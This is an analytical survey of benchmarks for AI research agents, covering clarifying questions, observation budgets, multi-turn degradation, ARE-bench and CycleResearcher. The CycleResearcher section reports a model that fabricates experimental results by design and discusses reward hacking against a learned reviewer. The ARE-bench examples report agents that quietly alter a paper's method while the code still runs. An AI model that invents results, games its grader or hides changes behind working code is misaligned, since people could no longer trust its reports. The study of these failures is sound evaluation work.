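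These gains mean that the agents' reports became more similar to one particular report, which the simulated user had access to, but not necessarily more accurate or better sourced.

A question's value also depends on whether the agent can act on the answer. A request for "follow-up work" on a paper could mean papers that cite it, recent extensions or papers that reuse one part of its method. *Multi-Turn Agentic Scientific Literature Search via Workflow Induction* (2026) introduces PaperPilot, an agent that can ask which the user means and then revises its search plan, a sequence of steps such as keyword search, citation tracing and filtering. The table shows how often systems placed at least one correct paper in their top five, with and without a chance to ask.

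| System | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, web search | 72.5% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4, web search and PaperPilot's tools | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, PaperPilot's tools | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| PaperPilot (trained Qwen3.5-9B) | n/a | 77.0% |

Asking questions helped GPT-5.4 but made the small untrained model worse. The share of the small model's search plans that failed to run rose from 2.0% to 9.5%, and a failed run scores zero. That can account for at most 7.5 points of the 11-point drop in its score, so the model probably also wrote worse plans after the conversation. Training removed the failures. PaperPilot has no result without questions, so its 77.0% doesn't show how much it gained from asking.

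### Whether simulated users answer as people do

The simulated user in PaperPilot's test can see details of the correct papers. Its instructions forbid it to reveal them, and software checks its answers for leaks. It may still give more helpful hints than a real user, who doesn't know the papers. Simulated users in the other tests also have the missing information, whereas real users may have forgotten it, misunderstand the question, or not have decided yet.

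Such mistakes lower the value of asking. In the example of the older patients, if the user's answer is wrong 20% of the time, asking yields 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is still better than the 0.6 from guessing. If it is wrong 30% of the time, asking yields 0.6, the same as guessing. A benchmark with a perfectly informed user therefore tends to overstate the benefit of asking.

Direct comparisons with people are few and small. Deng and colleagues had two people answer 100 of the agents' questions from the same hidden contexts that GPT-4o had seen. GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.76 and 0.69 (Cohen's kappa). This supports GPT-4o's interpretation of the contexts, but it doesn't show how users would answer without a written context to consult.

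Feng and colleagues had two people answer Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions on ten tasks. The average score was 71.25 without questions, 76.76 with human answers and 78.42 with simulated answers. Human answers therefore raised the score about three quarters as much as simulated answers did, although ten tasks are too few to measure the difference precisely.

PaperPilot's human study also suggests that rankings from a simulated user may not hold for real users. With the simulated user, GPT-5.4 with web search did slightly better than PaperPilot at placing a correct paper in the top five. Human participants, however, were satisfied with 74.7% of PaperPilot's papers and 32.0% of GPT-5.4's. This evidence is limited because the two measures differ and each participant completed only five sessions per system.

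Wu and colleagues varied the simulated researcher while keeping the scientific tasks fixed. They used four profiles, including a brief, direct communicator and one who gives detailed guidance and prefers familiar methods. For most of the leading models, the average score with these profiles was close to the score with no profile. However, GPT-5.5's score fell from 43.5 to 37.6 out of 100, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 26.4 to 31.6. Wu and colleagues don't claim that the profiles represent real researchers, so the results measure how sensitive agents are to different users but don't show how an agent would do with any actual group of researchers.

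### Choosing observations under a budget

When no user has the missing information, the agent has to get it from its environment. DiscoveryWorld, a virtual environment from 2024, was an early test of this. *MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game in which the agent must understand how the environment behaves to reach its goal. The outcome alone does not show whether an agent made the wrong observations or drew the wrong conclusion from good ones.

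*Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) separates collecting data from analysing it by running the same tasks with and without a limit on observations. The agent studies a simulated pair of stars and has to find, for example, their masses or the highest speed that one of them reaches. In the limited version, it can observe the stars' positions at up to 100 moments of its choice, in batches of at most ten, and can use earlier results to plan each batch. In the full version, it gets the complete record and only has to analyse it.

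| Model | Full record | Up to 100 observations | Observations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 73.9% | 49.4% | 33.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.5% | 21.5% | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 15.5% | 12.2 |

The drop from the first column to the second understates the difficulty of choosing observations, because the marking is more lenient in the limited version. An answer must be within 5% of the true value when the agent has the full record, but the permitted error with limited observations ranges from 5% to 70%, depending on how well an expert's method does with 100 evenly spaced observations. An agent can therefore pass many tasks by doing about as well as an expert who doesn't plan which observations to make.

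Planned observations can give much more accurate results than evenly spaced ones. In one system, the stars are near their closest approach only 0.2% of the time. An expert who planned when to observe found the closest distance to within 2% using 50 observations, while 100 evenly spaced observations gave an error of 70%. The agents also left most of their budget unused. Unused observations had no value, so by the decision rule an agent should have kept observing as long as another result might improve its answer. Koblischke and colleagues found that the agents stopped once they had a plausible answer, much as the agents in InteractComp did.

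Two runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 40 observations to find a star's highest speed show how much the choice of when to observe matters. In one run, the agent spread its first observations widely, noted when the star was moving fastest and observed those periods more closely. Its answer was 2% off. In the other, it did not keep track of those times and concentrated on periods when the star was slow, and its answer was 45% off.

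The agents also made assumptions without stating them. Some assumed a mass for a star, such as 1 gram, when they should have calculated it from the orbit. GPT-4o did this in 33% of its wrong solutions and 5% of its correct ones.

Another way to separate the two skills is to score the choice of experiment directly. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, use expected information gain, the average amount by which an experiment's result reduces uncertainty:

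EIG(d) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)],

where d is the experiment, θ is the unknown quantity, y is the result and H measures uncertainty in bits. The same measure works for questions to a user. The 60–40 uncertainty about the older patients is 0.97 bits. A question about age removes all of it, and a question about recent trials removes none. An agent can score well on this measure and still misread the results, so Gandhi and colleagues test the conclusion separately. The agent explains its findings in words, and a second agent uses the explanation to make predictions.

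Researchers can test inference alone by giving two methods the same observations. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) includes a baseline that predicts from the data the main agent chose to collect. Any difference in accuracy then comes from how each method used the data.

Real measurements also differ in price and precision. In MAD Physics, the agent chooses what to measure, when and how precisely, and more precise measurements use more of its budget. The agent then predicts how the system will behave later. Some versions alter the laws of physics, for example by making gravity weaken more slowly with distance, so that the agent can't rely on what it learned in training. The score depends on both the measurements and the inference, but one comparison shows the effect of planning the measurements. When Jain and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions for choosing measurements systematically,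 its average error in predicting moving objects under two altered laws fell from 38.7 times the size of the system to 0.49 times.

The newer Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well with and without these instructions. Even under normal physics, its error was 0.29, nearly a third of the size of the system, so having the right laws did not guarantee an accurate prediction. In a simpler test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the form of an altered law and only needed to estimate how strong the alteration was. Its estimates were consistently too low, closer to ordinary physics than its measurements warranted.

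## Continuing a research project over many interactions

A researcher who has worked with an agent for several weeks has given it most of the information it needs, but that information is scattered across dozens of messages and files. Suppose the team behind the reminder-app study asks the agent to add a new clinic's data to the results table. In an early message, the team decided to leave out patients who changed phones. The project folder holds the log of a run that crashed halfway and three versions of the analysis script, one of which counts those patients. If the agent uses that version, it can produce a tidy table that contradicts the rest of the paper.

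Agents can also damage the files they work on. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, through a few severe errors that came without warning.

### How ARE-bench restores an unfinished project

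ARE-bench (November 2026) tests whether an agent can take the next step in such a project without undoing earlier work. For each of the 75 tasks, Lin and colleagues rebuilt the researcher's project by replaying the file changes from a recorded session, stopping just before the original agent replied to the chosen request. They did not clean up the result, so it still contains drafts, outdated versions and failed attempts. The average workspace has 41 files, and in 65% of the tasks an agent wrote some of them.

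The agent also gets a brief in three parts. Background summarises the earlier requests that still apply, Requirements gives the current request and the location for saving the results, and Environment lists the available tools. By this point the researcher has sent an average of 36 messages. The agent can't ask the researcher clarifying questions.

A judge model, GLM-5.3, grades the delivered files against 1,173 yes-or-no checks, an average of 15.6 per task. Some checks cover requirements stated in the brief, and others cover unstated requirements that a competent researcher could infer from the project. Lin and colleagues found some of the unstated requirements by reading the researchers' later complaints. They kept these only if they could have been inferred at the time of the request, which is hard to judge fairly after reading the complaint.

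The tasks are harder than a typical request. Lin and colleagues kept only tasks of medium or high difficulty and usually looked for requests near the middle of a session. In a trial with ten sessions, GLM-5.3 passed 91.6% of the checks on tasks near the midpoint, compared with 95.9% just before it and 97.7% just after. (For general office work, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, had already rebuilt 200 tasks from user sessions, adding problems such as missing software and network failures.)

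### A repair that changes the method

One ARE-bench task concerns CylindFormer, a published method that estimates a camera's position by matching a photograph to a three-dimensional scan of the scene. The researcher and the agent were rebuilding the method from the paper because the official code had not been released. Training had started, but one part of the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) stayed at zero, and each iteration took about 28 seconds. The researcher asked the agent to fix the training, and the brief also requires it to continue the training and keep the method consistent with the paper.

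Two runs both got the training going again, with a non-zero loss and changing parameters. One passed all 20 checks and the other passed 16, because it had changed the method in four ways:

- It misaligned the scan's coordinates with the grid of features, which pushed some samples to the edge of the grid.
- It replaced two overlap tests with one. In the paper, two patches match if they overlap by more than 30% in both the image and the scan, and don't match if both overlaps are below 20%. Training ignores the cases in between.
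- It changed the loss for coarse matches, using squared distances between features instead of plain distances and altering the weights.
- It used the same changed formulas in the loss for fine matches.

The squared distances matter because the loss has two thresholds. In the usual form of this loss, training pulls matching features together until their distance is below 0.1 and pushes other pairs apart until their distance is above 1.4. The run kept both numbers but compared them with squared distances, so training would stop pulling at a distance of 0.32 and stop pushing at 1.18, too early in both cases. The program runs without errors either way. Lin and colleagues did not measure whether the changes made the camera estimates worse.

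In another run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept the name of a component that should combine each point with its neighbours, but wrote code that processes every point separately. Anyone who read only the names in the code would miss this.

Only two of the 20 checks come from requirements stated in the brief. The agent has to work out the other 18, mostly from the paper.

### Strict and partial scores

An agent that passes s of the n checks on a task gets partial credit of s ÷ n, but it succeeds in the strict sense only if it passes all n. Each model attempted every task three times.

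| Model | Strict success | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 66.2% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.9% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.6% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.8% | 85.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 86.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 28.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.8% | 79.7% |

GPT-6.1-Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex harness and the other models in Claude Code, so its lead may come partly from the harness. It cost about $2.17 per run, compared with $5.69 for Claude Opus 5.5.

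If GPT-6.1-Sol failed checks independently, it would pass all of them in about 31% of its runs (0.927^15.6). This is approximate because the number of checks varies between tasks and the partial scores weight tasks equally. The observed rate of 66% is still far higher, so the failures must cluster in some of the runs. The same calculation for Qwen3.8-27B gives about 3%, and the observed rate is 26%.

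GPT-6.1-Sol failed 76 of its 225 runs, and 47 of those missed only one or two checks. Its partial credit implies roughly 256 failed checks in total, so the other 29 failed runs must have missed about six or seven each on average. One mistake can cause several checks to fail, as the squared distances did in the CylindFormer repair.

Partial credit separates the models less than strict success does, and it can hide serious faults. The flawed CylindFormer repair gets 80% even though it trains with the wrong loss. But strict success treats a minor omission and a ruined experiment as the same failure. The choice of scoring also matters in ordinary conversation tests. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), the model Hy3 scored 42.8 points lower under strict scoring. The paper also reports scores weighted by the importance of each requirement.

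### Requirements inherited from earlier work

Lin and colleagues also sorted the checks by the source of each requirement, then recalculated strict success from the same files and verdicts. They first counted only the checks on the requested delivery and general professional norms. They then added the checks based on earlier decisions and on project materials such as papers, code and logs.

| Model | Delivery and general norms | With earlier decisions and project materials | All checks |
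|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

About half of these models' failed runs would have counted as successes if grading had ignored the project's history and materials. A benchmark that checks only whether an agent fulfilled the latest request would therefore overestimate how useful its work is to the project.

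Part of the drop is automatic, because adding checks can lower strict success but never raise it. Lin and colleagues do not compare the drop with the effect of adding the same number of ordinary checks. The growing gap between models is harder to explain this way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 were almost level on the narrow test but 11.6 points apart on the full one, so the inherited requirements seem to reveal a real difference. But Lin and colleagues compared only three of the seven models, chosen for their similar scores on the narrow test, and models with similar scores on one test will usually differ somewhat on another.

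Most failures involved wrong content, not missing files. GPT-6.1-Sol passed every completeness check in 83.1% of runs but every correctness check in only 71.1%. For each of the seven models, at least 85% of the failed runs contained a correctness error. In one such run, Qwen3.8-27B was revising a review of cuproptosis, a form of cell death caused by copper. It cited research on resistance to ferroptosis, which depends on iron, as if that research described the same mechanism.

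### Results by research stage

An agent passes a stage of a task if it passes all the checks for that stage. The table shows how often this happened and the average number of checks.

| Stage | Checks per task | GPT-6.1-Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and environment | 2.3 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| Survey | 4.3 | 88.5% | 84.6% | 77.7% |
| Code | 6.8 | 85.4% | 77.1% | 71.3% |
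| Analysis | 2.7 | 86.3% | 79.4% | 71.2% |
| Writing | 8.6 | 80.7% | 64.5% | 61.9% |
| Design | 6.5 | 73.2% | 76.4% | 59.5% |
| Execution | 5.2 | 76.8% | 66.7% | 57.4% |

Design and execution were among the three hardest stages for every model. Lin and colleagues suggest that feedback explains part of the difference in difficulty between stages. A failed installation produces an error message, but an experiment that can't answer the research question may run without errors.

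The number of checks also affects these scores. Data and environment may look easy partly because an agent has only two or three checks to pass. Analysis has almost as few, but agents passed it no more often than code, which has nearly seven. The individual analysis checks are therefore probably harder. Execution has fewer checks than code but a much lower score.

Skill at one stage did not guarantee skill at another. Kimi-K3 came third on code, at 74.0%, but last on writing, at 47.3%.

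### Changing the judge

To see how much the results depend on the judge, Lin and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash grade the same work on 9,874 checks from a subset of the tasks. The two judges agreed on 92.8% of verdicts (Cohen's kappa of 0.717). Qwen was usually more lenient when they disagreed, and overall it passed 88.0% of the checks, compared with 82.1% for DeepSeek.

The ranking by partial credit changed little between judges on the 20 tasks that all three had graded. GPT-6.1-Sol came first under each judge, and most changes involved models next to each other in the ranking. But a six-point difference between judges could move the strict scores a lot, because one changed verdict is enough to fail a task. Agreement between language models doesn't show that their verdicts are right, and Lin and colleagues have yet to compare those verdicts with independent human grades.

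### Why a summary is easier than a conversation

The brief in ARE-bench states which earlier decisions still apply, so the agent doesn't have to find them in a long conversation, and it doesn't see any wrong answers given along the way. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) found, with three small or older models, that searching a long conversation and seeing earlier wrong answers can both greatly reduce accuracy. In each 100-turn conversation, every message updated a shared record, such as the stock in several warehouses, and contained a question about it. With the full conversation as context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When a program replaced the conversation with an exact summary of the current record, average accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. A summary written by a model would probably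 help less, because it could contain errors.

Even a good summary of earlier messages can change a model's answer. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), removing the earlier messages from real conversations materially changed 44.7% of the answers to the last message. Replacing them with a compressed version still changed 30.8% of the answers.

### Information given in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a model learns the details of a task one message at a time. The study split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

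In one example, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. The split version mentions the melting last, so a model that has already answered "three hours" has to drop that answer and recalculate.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given all at once. GPT-4.1's score for writing database queries, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0. The change in wording from splitting the instruction explains little of the drop, because models that got all the pieces in a single message scored 95% as well as with the original. When the pieces came in separate messages, models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then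 rely on their earlier answers.

They also ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from consistency. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Giving the information in pieces lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so they conclude that the models mostly became less reliable and lost little ability. These measures are crude for the four kinds of task that are scored pass or fail. By the usual percentile formula, a model could drop from eight successes in ten runs to two, and its aptitude and unreliability would both stay at 100.

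On four kinds of task, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the complete instruction, 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces, and 76.6 when a final message restated every piece. Repeating the information therefore recovered only about half of the loss, probably because the earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation and continued to mislead the model. The brief in ARE-bench leaves out such answers, although some of their results may remain in the files.

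Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. Training results support this view. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to an instruction given piecemeal over a conversation as they would if it were given all at once. The models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

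### Newer models and changed instructions

Researchers also change their minds, so an agent has to know which instructions still apply. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models on conversations of up to seven messages in which the user added details, revised them and switched between related tasks. The last message always led to the original task, so the original answer key still applied. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, from 65% to 57% on web-style search and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points on software repairs, while some models scored zero, at least partly because agents ran out of tool calls.

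The drop does not always occur. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites, GPT-4o did better when it received the requirements over several messages, perhaps because each step was simpler.

A suggestion the user has rejected can still affect a model's answer. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 414 tasks. In one, the user is buying four bags, suggests two instead, and then decides to keep four. The correct total is $300, but a model that uses the rejected number gets $150. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models.

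| Version of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Details spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Same, with an extra clarification | 51.0% |
| Same, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| Same, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

When a rejected suggestion made a model fail a task it had otherwise solved, about 60% of the wrong answers included the suggestion. Research discussions contain many abandoned ideas, so this kind of error could easily affect a long project.

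The drop from 91.7% to 55.4% should be interpreted more cautiously. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna fell only from 96% to 93%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at 99%. On database queries, however, five models of very different strength all scored between 42% and 43%, which suggests that something in the test itself limits their scores. For example, only the final reply counts, so a model that gave the right query earlier and merely confirmed it at the end might get no credit.

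Coding agents' results may also depend on how a specification was revised, even when the final version is the same. *SpecPath* (2026) gave agents five software tasks, either as a direct specification or as a series of revisions that ended in an equivalent one. In 35 of the 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one revised version. Average accuracy was nearly the same for direct and revised specifications, so ordinary variation between runs may explain many of these failures.

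### LongDS-Bench and analyses that build up over time

The conversations in these tests usually lead to one final answer, whereas each request in a data analysis can depend on several earlier results. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns public data-analysis notebooks into 68 tasks with 2,225 requests, about 33 per task. A coding agent produced most of the tasks, and human experts reviewed them. The agent being tested sees the whole conversation and works in a notebook that keeps its variables between requests.

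Some requests update the analysis permanently, while others test a temporary change or return to an earlier version. In one task, the agent looks for promising film markets for Netflix over 36 requests. Request 18 changes the minimum length of a "long" film for that request only. Request 24 takes the top markets from request 23 but uses their scores from request 12, before the analysis penalised markets that depend on a few directors. An agent that kept only the latest table would have to rebuild the earlier one to answer.

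Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average accuracy, at 48.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 43.5%. Accuracy across the five models fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last tenth. Between 52% and 69% of each model's errors involved earlier results or decisions. The most common kind was an otherwise correct analysis that started from a wrong earlier result.

Later requests may also be harder, so length may not be the only cause of the decline. The test may also overstate the problem for supervised work. A researcher who noticed a wrong table at request 5 could correct it before it affected the next 30 answers.

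Agents also took fewer steps per request as a task went on, which left less opportunity to check their earlier work. Xu and colleagues tried clearing the notebook's variables once during each task while keeping the conversation. This slightly improved later answers on tasks where the agent had been doing badly, but substantially lowered accuracy where it had been doing well. They suggest clearing the variables removes accumulated errors along with useful results. Chance may explain some of the improvement, since tasks picked for a poor result in one run tend to go better in the next.

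## CycleResearcher and other tests of the whole research cycle

A research project normally ends with a paper, which reviewers criticise and the team revises. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) aimed to automate this cycle for machine learning in *CycleResearcher*. They trained one language model, CycleResearcher, to write papers and another, CycleReviewer, to review them. They then used the reviews to improve CycleResearcher.

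The system covers less of the cycle than this suggests. CycleResearcher starts from a list of references with their abstracts, so it never searches for literature. It calls no tools, which means it isn't an agent in the strict sense, and it runs no experiments. It makes up the experimental results by design, because real experiments would have slowed down the training. Weng and colleagues say so openly and state that they don't advocate using language models to write papers. The scores therefore measure how convincing a paper is as a text. (In one example, AI Scientist, a separate system that can run experiments, carried out a study that CycleResearcher had designed.)

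### How CycleResearcher learns to write

Weng and colleagues built two datasets. Research-14k contains papers that major conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, 12,696 for training and 802 later ones for testing. Each paper comes with the abstracts of the works it cites and an outline that another language model extracted from the text. Review-5k contains 4,991 papers from ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and more than 16,000 reviews of them.

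CycleResearcher is trained on Research-14k to alternate between outlining a paper and writing it. It first outlines the motivation and main idea, then writes the title, abstract, introduction and method. Next it outlines the experiments and their invented results, then writes them up. Finally, it analyses these results and writes the conclusion.

CycleReviewer is trained on Review-5k to simulate a panel of reviewers. It writes several reviews of a paper, starting with the most critical, and gives an overall score from 1 to 10 in each. It then summarises the reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper. The paper's score is the average of these overall scores.

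The two models then work together in a loop:

1. CycleResearcher writes three papers from the reference list of a recent paper.
2. CycleReviewer scores all three.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring papers form a pair, and the third drops out.
4. A training method called SimPO makes CycleResearcher more likely to write papers like the better one and less likely to write papers like the worse one.
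5. The updated model writes new papers for the next round.

For a reference list x, a better paper y₊ and a worse paper y₋, training minimises

L = −log σ[ (β ÷ |y₊|) log π(y₊|x) − (β ÷ |y₋|) log π(y₋|x) − γ ] − λ log π(y₊|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to paper y, |y| is the paper's length in tokens (words or parts of words), σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, γ and λ are constants. Longer texts have lower total probabilities, so dividing by length puts long and short papers on the same footing. The constant γ sets a margin by which the better paper should win.

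The last term prevents a side effect of the first, which can fall even when both papers become less likely. Suppose β is 2, γ is 1, and the model assigns the better paper an average log-probability of −1.00 per token and the worse one −0.95. The first term of the loss is then 1.39. If training moves the two values to −0.90 and −1.50, it falls to 0.60. It also falls to 0.60 if they move to −1.50 and −2.10, which makes both papers less likely. The last term penalises this because it depends only on the probability of the better paper. When Weng and colleagues removed it, the model began to repeat itself and make serious errors, and its average review score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

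Weng and colleagues trained versions with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters. In the loop, they cut each text to its first 10,000 tokens for the two larger versions and to its first 18,000 for the smallest. The larger versions may therefore have learned little from the later parts of long papers, which could help explain why the largest scored lowest.

### Whether the reviewer model beats a human reviewer

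CycleReviewer's scores are only as reliable as its judgement. Weng and colleagues report that it predicts review scores better than an individual human reviewer. Nobody knows a paper's true score, so they compared each prediction with the average score from the paper's other reviewers. Human reviewers missed that average by 1.16 points and CycleReviewer by 0.92, which is 21% less, although the abstract gives 26.89%. Mean squared error fell from 2.34 to 1.43, or by 39%, although the text gives 48.77%.

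This test favours any steady predictor over a single person. Let q be the average score that a very large panel would give a paper. One reviewer's score differs from q by a random amount with variance σ². The average of m other reviewers also differs from q, with variance σ² ÷ m. If these deviations are independent, the expected squared difference between the one reviewer and the others' average is

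σ² + σ² ÷ m.

For a model that misses q by a mean square of δ², it is

δ² + σ² ÷ m.

The model therefore wins whenever δ² is smaller than σ², meaning that it deviates less from the panel's view than one person with individual tastes does. It can do this without detecting anything in the paper that a reviewer would overlook.

Review-5k has about three reviews per paper, so m is about 2. The human error of 2.34 then implies that σ² is about 1.56, and the other values follow from these.

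| Predictor | Formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | σ² + σ²/2 | 2.34 |
| Average of two further reviewers | σ²/2 + σ²/2 | 1.56 |
| CycleReviewer | δ² + σ²/2 | 1.43 |
| Perfect knowledge of q | σ²/2 | 0.78 |

By this estimate, CycleReviewer predicts a panel's average rating about as well as two or three extra reviewers would. A program that gave every paper 5.53, the average rating in the test set, would do equally well if q had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, but the comparison doesn't include such a baseline.

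CycleReviewer's verdict matched the conference's decision to accept or reject on 74.24% of papers, so it does more than repeat the average. GPT-4o matched the decision on 52.58%, and its F1, averaged over the two verdicts, was almost exactly what a model would get by giving every paper the same verdict. Individual human reviewers matched the decision 75.40% of the time, slightly more often than CycleReviewer, but they had some advantage because the conference took their scores into account.

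All these tests use papers that people submitted to a conference, so they don't show how accurate CycleReviewer is on papers with invented results or papers from a model trained to get high scores from it.

### Simulated scores and human scores

In the main test, CycleReviewer scored six groups of papers. The preprints are 955 machine learning and computer vision papers from September 2024.

| Papers | Average score | Share that CycleReviewer would accept |
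|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | n/a |
| CycleResearcher, 72 billion parameters | 5.38 | 33.64% |
| CycleResearcher, 12 billion parameters | 5.36 | 35.13% |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | 29.63% |
| CycleResearcher, 123 billion parameters | 5.15 | 24.28% |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 0% |

The smallest CycleResearcher scored 0.12 points above the preprints and 0.33 below the accepted papers, but it had been trained to raise this score. With supervised training alone, it scored 5.12, below the preprints, so its entire lead over them came from training against the model that graded the test. Using a reviewer model that had played no part in the training would have made the test fairer. Goel and colleagues used a second grader in this way when they trained a model to write research plans, so that they could detect when higher scores stopped meaning better plans.

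AI Scientist's score comes from only ten papers. The comparison with CycleResearcher also isn't quite fair, because AI Scientist runs experiments and has to report even weak results, while CycleResearcher can invent results that support its idea.

Weng and colleagues also asked three experts in language processing to grade papers under the ICLR 2024 guidelines. Each expert read ten papers by the smallest CycleResearcher model and ten by AI Scientist, without author information. CycleResearcher's papers averaged 4.8 and AI Scientist's averaged 3.6. The conference's own reviewers had given papers submitted to ICLR 2024 an average of 5.54, and accepted papers an average of 6.44.

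The experts also graded three qualities on a scale from 1 to 4. They graded papers that CycleReviewer had picked as the best of 100, while the simulated grades in the table are for ordinary papers by the same model.

| Quality | CycleReviewer, ordinary papers | Experts, selected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 2.71 | 2.6 |
| Presentation | 2.70 | 2.8 |
| Contribution | 2.60 | 2.2 |

CycleReviewer's scores differ most from the experts' on contribution, which includes novelty. CycleReviewer can't search the literature and has a knowledge cutoff of January 2024, so it may mistake an old idea for a new one. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The experts rated presentation highest, which fits how CycleResearcher was trained. It could imitate the form of thousands of accepted papers but couldn't test whether its ideas worked.

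### Choosing the best of 100 papers

Writing a paper with a language model is cheap, so a user can generate many and keep the one that CycleReviewer scores highest. This raised the average score from 5.36 for a single paper to 7.02 for the best of 100, above the 5.69 for accepted conference papers. But the experts gave papers selected this way a score of 4.8.

CycleReviewer gave accepted conference papers 5.69, lower than the 6.44 that ICLR's reviewers gave theirs, so it is not simply more generous than people. It scored the selected papers 1.33 points higher than accepted papers, while the experts' grades for them were 1.64 points below the ICLR reviewers' 6.44. The exact gap is uncertain because the experts graded no human papers and may have been stricter than the average ICLR reviewer, especially as Weng and colleagues had told them to look for flaws in the experiments.

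Some gap of this kind is to be expected when someone selects papers with an imperfect judge. Suppose the judge's score S is the paper's quality Q plus an independent error E:

S = Q + E.

The paper with the highest S is likely to have both an above-average Q and a lucky E. If Q and E follow normal distributions, the expected gain in quality from selection is

gain in Q = gain in S × Var(Q) ÷ [Var(Q) + Var(E)].

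Here the gain in S is 1.66 points (7.02 − 5.36). The real part of that gain is 0.83 points if quality and error each account for half of the variance, and 0.42 points if error accounts for three quarters.

The share due to error may well be high here. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 1.66 points implies that the scores' standard deviation was about 0.66 points. By the earlier estimate, CycleReviewer's typical error on human papers is about 0.8 points. All 100 papers come from the same model, so they probably differ less in quality than conference submissions do, which gives the judge's errors more influence on which paper scores highest.

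The experts didn't grade any unselected papers by CycleResearcher, so the 4.8 doesn't show whether the selection improved the papers, or by how much.

Training in the loop is also a form of selection, because the model learns from whichever of three papers CycleReviewer rates highest. Its effect can be stronger than that of picking from a fixed pool, since the model can learn to produce features CycleReviewer overrates. Weng and colleagues mention this risk, known as reward hacking, and give superficial aspects of the writing as an example.

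Even good judges would have trouble evaluating papers whose experiments never took place. Si and colleagues found that ratings of a language model's ideas fell substantially after researchers carried out the ideas. A test of whether a system can do research has to include work that can fail.

### AstaBench and the cost of an answer

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), combines 11 benchmarks that together contain more than 2,400 problems from different stages of research. Agents get standard tools, including a notebook for running code and a search engine that can hide papers published after a set date. This makes it easier to tell a better agent from one that has access to more papers.

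Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents. The table compares the best, Ai2's own Asta v0, with GPT-5 in a plain ReAct loop. Asta v0 sends each problem to an agent specialised for that kind of task. The average cost per problem is in brackets.

| Category | Typical task | Asta v0 | GPT-5 with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Find papers or write a cited answer | 62.2% ($0.58) | 54.6% ($0.30) |
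| Code | Reproduce results from a paper's code | 47.6% ($0.19) | 55.0% ($0.35) |
| Data analysis | Find a hypothesis that a dataset supports | 33.2% ($0.25) | 30.5% ($0.09) |
| Whole projects | Run a study and report on it | 68.8% ($12.57) | 36.1% ($0.49) |
| Overall | | 53.0% ($3.40) | 44.0% ($0.31) |

Asta v0's nine-point lead comes almost entirely from the whole projects, on which it cost about 26 times as much as GPT-5. It leads by an average of one point across the other three categories.

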